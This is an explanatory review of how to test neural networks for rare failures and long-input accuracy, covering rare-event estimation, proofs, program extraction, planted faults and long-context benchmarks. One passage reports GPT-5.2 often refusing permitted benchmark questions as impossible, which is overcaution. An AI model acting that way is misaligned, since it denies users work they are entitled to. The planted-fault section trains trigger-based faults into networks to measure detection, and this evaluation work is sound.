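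This method was closer to the truth on average than recombining activations, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on whether overestimates or underestimates matter more. Recombining activations tends to overestimate, so it did better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, and it is probably the better choice for a tester who wants to rule out failures.

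Parts of the flip-flop task would suit these methods. A tester could fix the sequence of instructions, make every written bit a 1, and draw the ignored bits at random. The right answer to every read would then be 1, and an output of 0 would be the rare event. The estimate would apply only to strings of that length and design. Wu and Hilton's inputs had at most 34 tokens, so their results don't show how accurate the methods would be on long inputs.

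Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate a trend instead of making a direct estimate. For each query in a test set, they consider how likely the model is to produce the unwanted behaviour each time it is asked. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highest probability is one in a billion among 100 queries, one in 10 million among 1,000, and one in 100,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, it will be about one in 1,000 among 100,000 queries.

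Such a forecast can warn of a failure that no test has produced. But it can't predict failures on kinds of query missing from the test set, and it extrapolates to more queries, not longer ones. If a model works at 100 symbols but breaks at 1,000 because it runs out of positions, a forecast from 100-symbol queries would not show this.

### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

A proof about the network's parameters can cover every input in a distribution without running the network on each one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) gives such proofs for small transformers that output the largest of K numbers. The proofs use mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts.

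Suppose the task is to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Checking every input takes 16.8 million runs. Suppose also that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it. We could then calculate how much attention each smaller number can draw away from each larger one, which means checking only about 2,000 pairs. If the largest number always keeps enough attention, this proves that the answer is always right.

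*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes an approach in which a program takes the network's parameters and the explanation and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy on a stated distribution. A wrong explanation can make this bound uselessly low, but not too high. Gross and colleagues found that the tightness of the bound could therefore measure how faithful an explanation is.

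The parts of the network that the explanation leaves out have small effects that may largely cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer. These allowances add up, which Gross and colleagues call a key obstacle to short proofs. Even for their single-layer, attention-only transformers, which lack the further processing steps of ordinary transformers, they could not shorten one part of the proof much.

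A proved bound on accuracy is stronger evidence than any test score for the input distribution it covers. It applies to long inputs only if that distribution includes them, and a bound below 100% still allows counterexamples.

### Turning a transformer into a program

With a readable program for what a network computes, a tester could see what the network does at any length. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract such programs from ordinary small transformers. They write the programs in a language that is closely related to C-RASP and has operations matching the steps inside a transformer.

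They first translate the whole network into a program. The translation is exact if a simpler operation can replace the rescaling of activations between layers. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, this program has 16,201,616 lines. They then remove every line that has little effect on the output and replace learned tables of numbers with simple operations where they can. The three remaining lines calculate each symbol's share of the string and choose the symbol with the largest share.

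The networks had one to four layers and trained on strings of up to 50 symbols. Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network's output at every scored position on at least 90% of random strings of up to 150 symbols.

They found networks that generalised to 150 symbols for eight of their eleven algorithmic tasks, and could extract a program from each. For parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols, they found no such network and no extraction succeeded. They found networks that generalised for 14 of 17 formal languages, and extraction worked for nine of them.

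Huang and colleagues conclude that transformers which generalise in length often do so by running a simple program. Their results with different random seeds show that the link is not exact. They trained ten networks for each of eight tasks:

| Task | Program extracted | At least 90% accurate at 101–150 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 2 | 0 |
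| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no symbol repeated | 7 | 7 |
| Copying, no pair of symbols repeated | 7 | 10 |
| Copying in reverse, no symbol repeated | 9 | 8 |

Program extraction succeeded on at least three networks that did not generalise and failed on at least three that did. An extracted program therefore does not prove that the network generalises, but if it faithfully captures a wrong rule, it might show the tester why the network fails.

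A program extracted from a network can also match it on short inputs but not on long ones. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 symbols but did badly on longer strings. When the program had to match the network only up to 50 symbols, they could extract one for three of the six networks, but those programs did not match the networks on longer strings. A tester who extracted a program from short inputs alone could have found the right rule and wrongly expected the network to follow it at length 150.

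A program is most useful for suggesting which inputs to test. The program for copying strings without repeats finds where the current symbol appeared in the original and writes the symbol that followed it there. If the symbol appears twice, the program has two places to continue from, so strings with repeats are worth testing. Wen and colleagues suspected a similar cause when leading language models failed to copy repetitive text.

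Another program, for brackets nested up to four deep, works with shares of the string instead of counts. One extra open bracket changes the share of open brackets by 0.7 percentage points in a string of 150 symbols, but by only 0.007 points in a string of 15,000. A small fixed inaccuracy in the network would therefore matter much more in the longer string, and we would expect errors to appear as strings get longer. The network's accuracy did fall slightly, from 100% at 51–100 symbols to 98.3% at 101–150, but Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

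The 90% threshold is much too loose to establish exact correctness, because even if the program is identical to the target rule, the network may differ from it on up to one random string in ten. The match was also measured on random strings of up to 150 symbols, so it can't rule out rare errors or show how the network behaves at 1,000 symbols. A readable program can also be hard to check. Huang and colleagues prove that a version of their language computes exactly the same rules as C-RASP. No general method can decide whether a C-RASP program matches a target rule. People can often check a three-line program by hand, but perhaps not one with 300 lines.

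Whether this would work on large language models is unknown. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, but it might contain simple programs for particular tasks.

### Measuring a search with planted faults

A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if it would probably have found a fault that was there. The tester can measure this by planting known faults and counting how many the search finds. The person running the search should not know which faults were planted.

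Suppose the search finds 40 of 50 planted faults. Its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. If the tester thought it 50% likely that the real model had a fault of this kind, a search that finds nothing lowers that to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. With a detection rate of 10%, the same result would lower it only to 47%.

The detection rate depends heavily on the kind of fault. For example, an addition model could be tested on 100-digit numbers in two ways. One test uses 10,000 random sums. The other uses 1,000 sums, each constructed to have a carry that passes through 1 to 50 columns, with every length equally likely.

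| Planted fault | Chance that random sums find it | Chance that constructed carries find it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores carries from more than 5 columns away | 99% | practically 100% |
| Ignores carries from more than 10 columns away | 0.004% | practically 100% |
| Ignores carries from more than 60 columns away | practically zero | practically zero |
| Wrong whenever the first number contains 77777777 | 0.8% | 0.08% |

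If the tester had planted only the first two faults, the constructed carries would have detected every fault. The third fault shows that the carries should be longer, which is easy to fix. The fourth has nothing to do with carries, and the search for carries is worse at finding it than random testing because it uses fewer sums. An overall detection rate would mostly reflect which faults the tester chose to plant, so it is better to report a separate rate for each kind of fault.

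If a search method uses only inputs and outputs, the tester can plant a fault by adding code that changes the model's answer on chosen inputs. This does not work for a search that reads the network's internal states, because the added code leaves them unchanged. The tester has to train the fault into a copy of the network instead, for example by continuing training with wrong answers for strings that contain a certain block. Training may not produce the intended fault, so the tester then has to confirm that the copy fails on new strings with that block and is still right on others.

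Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. A fault that someone can describe in a sentence often has a simple trigger, while the flip-flop transformers' errors followed no single simple pattern. It is therefore useful to test the search on networks with known natural failures too. The tester could train several networks that differ only in their seed, find the ones that fail on long inputs, and check whether the search also identifies them when it uses different inputs. Wu and Hilton's experiment has a similar advantage, because the rare outputs came from ordinary training and their frequency was already known from 4.3 billion runs.

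## Testing language models on long documents

Leading language models accept very long inputs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, can take in a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. People use such models to ask questions about contracts, company records, books and code. Parity and addition give testers two things that they lack when checking whether a model's answers stay correct as these documents get longer.

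Nobody can write down a target rule that takes a novel and a question and returns the right answer. The tester therefore has to rely on people who have read the novel, or build a text around an answer that is already known.

The other is the training length, which developers often don't disclose. If a model fails at 200,000 tokens, the tester usually can't tell whether it failed to generalise to longer inputs or did badly at a length it had trained on. Tests on long documents therefore measure how accuracy changes with length, but only sometimes measure length generalisation in the strict sense.

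### Four kinds of question and their shortcuts

Most tests follow one of four designs. The items below are invented examples.

| Design | Example | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| One fact hidden in filler | Someone has added "The blue locker opens with 4471" to a novel. What opens the blue locker? | Find the sentence that shares words with the question |
| Several facts to combine | Someone has scattered "Mary picked up the key" and "Mary went to the cellar" through a novel. Where is the key? | Pick out the added sentences by their style and name the last place in them |
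| Counting over the whole text | Here are 2,500 app reviews. Are more of them positive or negative? | Read only the first hundred |
| Questions on a real book | Here is a detective novel. Did the doctor lie to protect his sister? | Remember a plot summary, or guess from one chapter |

A word processor's search function could find the blue locker. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that a hidden sentence is easier to find when it is unrelated to the text around it. The question about Mary has the same weakness, because once a model has separated the added sentences from the novel, it has only a few lines left to reason about.

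A model can do well on counting tasks after reading only part of the text. If 60% of the reviews are positive and they come in random order, the first hundred have a positive majority 97% of the time. If 52% are positive, that falls to about 62%. Nearly even splits are therefore a much better test of whether a model has used the whole text.

Questions about code have similar shortcuts. A model asked which functions would break after a change might guess from the functions' names without tracing how they call one another.

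### Longer text and harder questions

Adding filler to a document doesn't necessarily make a question about it harder. Bueno, Lotufo and Nogueira (2024) make this point in *Lissard*, a set of seven tasks in which a model must apply a simple rule many times. They measure length by the number of items the model must apply the rule to. In their counting task, for example, the correct answer for "three onions, two potatoes, and a cabbage" is 6.

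GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were right almost every time with up to 7 objects, but less than half the time with 12 to 17. A list of 17 objects is only a few lines long, so the models failed on inputs far shorter than many of the texts they had trained on. Both models are now several generations old and were not told to write out their working, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

If a tester replaces a 20-page document with a 200-page one that contains the same relevant sentence, the model has more text to search but no more reasoning to do. If the tester instead increases the number of payments to add up from 20 to 200, both the text and the calculation get longer, and either could cause a lower score. Changing one while holding the other constant separates their effects, as it did for the number of bits and the number of ones in parity.

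*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) takes the first approach and reports that accuracy falls with length even when the models can retrieve everything they need. Length alone can therefore reduce accuracy, although Bueno and colleagues are right that it is a poor measure of a question's difficulty.

### Removing the matching words

Early tests with one hidden fact became too easy for leading models. In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues published RULER, which added harder tasks. Some hide several facts, some require the model to follow a chain of references, and one requires it to find the most common words in a long list.

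RULER also popularised the idea of an effective length, the longest input at which a model still scores above a fixed threshold. The threshold was 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. But many of RULER's questions still contained words from the passage the model had to find.

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed this clue in *NOLIMA*. In one of their hidden sentences, a character called Yuki lives next door to the Semper Opera House. The question is which character has been to Dresden. The question and the sentence share no useful words, so the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

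The study used 58 pairs of questions and hidden sentences. Each sentence appeared at 26 depths in five filler texts made from books, which gave 7,540 tests at each length. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the length it could accept. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score by that length.

GPT-4o answered almost every question correctly on the short texts, so its errors at 32,000 tokens didn't come from ignorance about Dresden. Modarressi and colleagues also put the matching words back by asking directly who lives next to the Semper Opera House. A Llama model that had done badly on the indirect questions was then almost always right, even at 32,000 tokens. These results show that the models had trouble finding a relevant passage in a long text without matching words.

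The 7,540 tests repeat only 58 pairs in different places, so a new set of questions could give a noticeably different score.

More recent results show a similar contrast in small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task from RULER:

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
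|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

Judged on RULER alone, these models cope fairly well with 32,000 tokens, but between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens Qwen2.5-7B lost more than half of its NoLiMa score and only about a ninth of its RULER score. This comparison is looser than the one in the original NoLiMa study, because the two tests use different questions. Small models may also not know some of the facts that NoLiMa requires, but that would lower their scores at every length, so it doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score fell so much more as the documents got longer.

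The paper's method adjusts how the model encodes positions to suit the question. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%, which suggests that some of the errors came from failing to find the passage rather than failing to understand it.

The choice of filler also affects scores. *UNREAL* (2026) compared random filler with passages that a search system had retrieved for the question, always keeping the relevant passage in the input. The retrieved passages lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew with the number of passages. A score with random filler is therefore probably too optimistic for a folder of similar contracts.

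### Questions that need the whole text

A model can pass any of these retrieval tests by finding the right passage and ignoring the rest. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) designed *Oolong* to prevent this. In its synthetic half, the text is a long list of short items, such as app reviews or news headlines, each with a date and a user ID. The model has to classify each item and combine the results, for example to decide whether negative reviews became more common after a certain date.

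The individual items are easy. Bertsch and colleagues also removed any that two models both misclassified, which was at most 0.6% of a dataset. Scores still fell steeply as the lists got longer:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% | 81.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 76.1% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 55.7% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8% | 47.3% | 23.1% |
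| DeepSeek R1 | 13.9% | 12.9% | 11.9% |

The other half of OOLONG uses transcripts of Critical Role, a show where people play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans had recorded the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, which gave Bertsch and colleagues an answer key. One question is how many rolls an episode contains. GPT-5 scored 58.7% with one episode and 36.5% with three, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 64.7% to 54.1%.

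GPT-5 did worse when it searched for relevant passages than when it read the whole transcript. With a search tool and up to five steps, it scored 16 points lower on one episode and 18 points lower on two. This is good evidence that this kind of search is not enough, though a better search system might score higher.

They also wrote the correct category next to each item in the synthetic lists, so that the model only had to select and count. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer lists. Misclassified items therefore explain little of the decline.

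Part of the decline may come from the scoring. For numerical answers, a model gets 0.75<sup>d</sup> of a point if its answer is off by d. A list of 128,000 tokens can hold about 2,500 app reviews. If half are positive and the model's count is 1% too low, the count is off by about 12 and gets 3% of a point. In a list of 8,000 tokens, with about 80 positive reviews, the same 1% is less than one review, so the model would lose at most a quarter of a point. So a model with the same percentage error at both lengths would score much lower on the longer list. This doesn't affect questions whose answer is a category, date or user ID, which are scored by exact match.

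Many of the low scores also come from models that gave no answer. With lists of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit while still reasoning in 64% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 45% of cases at that length but in only 12% at 512,000 tokens, where its score was slightly higher. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored zero at every length because it almost never finished, while the ordinary version averaged 41%.

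GPT-5.2 often refused, describing the task as impossible or intractable. At 256,000 tokens it attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right, so its overall score was much higher despite its lower accuracy on attempted questions. A tester should report refusals, unfinished answers and wrong answers separately, because they need different fixes.

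A program could solve the synthetic tasks more reliably by giving the model one item at a time and adding up the results. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that most people give a model the whole document and ask their question. Their scores apply to that use, not to a system that splits the work.

### Answers from memory

A model may have seen a famous book, or discussions of it, during training. The simplest check is to ask the questions without the text. Bertsch and colleagues gave three models the episode numbers and 100 questions about Critical Role, but no transcripts, and ran each model three times. The best of the nine runs got 6 questions right. The correct answers appeared to be lucky guesses, such as naming a type of roll that is common in the game. Memorised statistics therefore can't explain much of the models' success with the transcripts.

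*One Thousand and One Pairs* deals with this problem by using recently published novels. People who had read them wrote pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. In an invented example, one claim is "Anna burns the letter because she recognises the handwriting" and the other replaces "handwriting" with "signature". A pair counts only if the model judges both claims correctly, so guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o had the highest score, 55.8%. The models did much better on pairs that a single sentence could settle than on those that required reasoning about the whole book.

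This approach gets weaker with time because a book that was new in 2024 may be in the training data of a 2026 model, along with reviews and summaries of it. The tester therefore has to keep finding new books and new readers.

Another approach is to make the text contradict facts the model learned in training. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) does this in a version of NoLiMa with texts of up to a million characters. It measures length in characters because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Some texts include a second sentence that conflicts with world knowledge. In the Dresden example, this sentence might place the Semper Opera House in Vienna. A model that ignored it and relied on its training would answer incorrectly.

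The model must also cite the sentences that support its answer, which shows when a right answer lacks the right evidence. But the contradictions make the test less like ordinary use, where many people would prefer a model to question a false statement in a document. A model could therefore score low because it failed to read the false claims or because it was reluctant to accept them.

### Scores in late 2026

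Several developers report results on MRCR, a test built from long conversations. The user asks for many similar pieces of writing, then asks the model to reproduce one of them, such as the second poem on a certain topic. In the eight-needle version, eight pieces match the description. Matching words can narrow the conversation down to those eight, but a model that then picked one at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

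These are published scores for inputs of up to a million tokens on MRCR v2:

| Model | Input length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 million | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 million | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

The OpenAI scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *GPT-6 Astra* also gives Astra a score of 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. The scores for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. Research & Development World reports Google's figure for Gemini 3 Pro, and All Things How gives the figure for Opus 4.7, citing Anthropic's documentation.

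Astra's result shows that the best model's score on this test no longer drops steeply on very long inputs. In the winter of 2025–26, a common complaint was that models could accept a million tokens but use only a fraction of them well. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 77% at 128,000 tokens but 26.3% at a million.

The comparison between companies is rough. The developers ran the tests themselves, and Research & Development World notes that changes to MRCR make older scores hard to compare with newer ones. OpenAI reports the highest score across reasoning settings and gives no Claude or Gemini scores for this test. Developers may also have tuned their models for MRCR, since they know readers will use it to compare them.

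A newer model can be worse at retrieving information from long inputs. All Things How reports that Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens, slightly above The Decoder's figure, while its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2% despite being better at software engineering. Someone who upgraded because of the coding scores could have ended up with a model that was much worse at this kind of retrieval.

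High scores on MRCR also don't carry over to other long tasks. Bertsch and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR but worse than GPT-5 on OOLONG. In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of links between points and has to work out which points can be reached by following them. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists Claude Mythos Preview at 80.0%, Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and GPT-5.5 at 45.4% on inputs of more than 128,000 tokens, but All Things How lists Opus 4.6 at 91.9% on MRCR at 256,000 tokens.

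Recent commercial models, including Opus 5.5, also fell to chance on the harder levels of StateBench, on inputs far shorter than a million tokens. Astra's MRCR score therefore doesn't show that models have overcome the problems that NoLiMa and OOLONG revealed. The published scores on those two tests are for older models, so they don't show how Astra would do on them. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra* lists an independent score of 81% on an unnamed test of "long-context reasoning", which is a reason to expect weaker results on harder questions.

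### What long items cost

Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, so one question about a million-token document costs at least $10. AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* says that requests above about 272,000 tokens cost more. Even at the basic price, the 300 error-free tests needed to bound the error rate at 1% would cost $3,000 for a single length. Repeating all 7,540 NoLiMa tests at a million tokens would cost about $75,000. These figures exclude the cost of the model's output.

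Testers respond by using fewer questions or reusing texts. Bueno and colleagues limited each range of lengths to 75 examples, citing the cost of paid models. A perfect score on 75 examples is still consistent with an error rate of 3.9%.

The synthetic half of OOLONG has 400 questions at each length but only 16 texts, with 25 questions about each. A provider can store a text after the first question and charge less for reading it again. At Astra's basic price, 400 separate texts of 128,000 tokens would cost about $510. Using 16 texts for 25 questions each would cost about $70, if rereading stored text costs $1 per million tokens, the price AI2SQL gives.

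Using fewer questions makes the score less certain. If we treat Gemini 3 Pro's 62.4% at 128,000 tokens as the result of 400 independent right-or-wrong questions, the standard error is √(0.624 × 0.376 / 400), or 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly 58% to 67%.

But 25 questions about one text are not independent, because if the text is unusually confusing, the model may do badly on many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the results for any two questions on the same text have a correlation of 0.1. The 400 questions then provide as much information as about 118 independent ones (400 / (1 + 24 × 0.1)), and the interval widens to 54% to 71%. Under either calculation, Claude Sonnet 4's 1.7-point lead over GPT-5 at the same length could easily be due to chance.

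A tester with a fixed budget should usually prefer more texts with fewer questions each, even though each question then costs more on average. Publishing the result for each text would let readers calculate the confidence interval without guessing how strongly answers about the same text are correlated.

Tests of AI agents also include few long tasks. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. Length here means working time rather than input length, since a task that takes days can begin with a one-line instruction.
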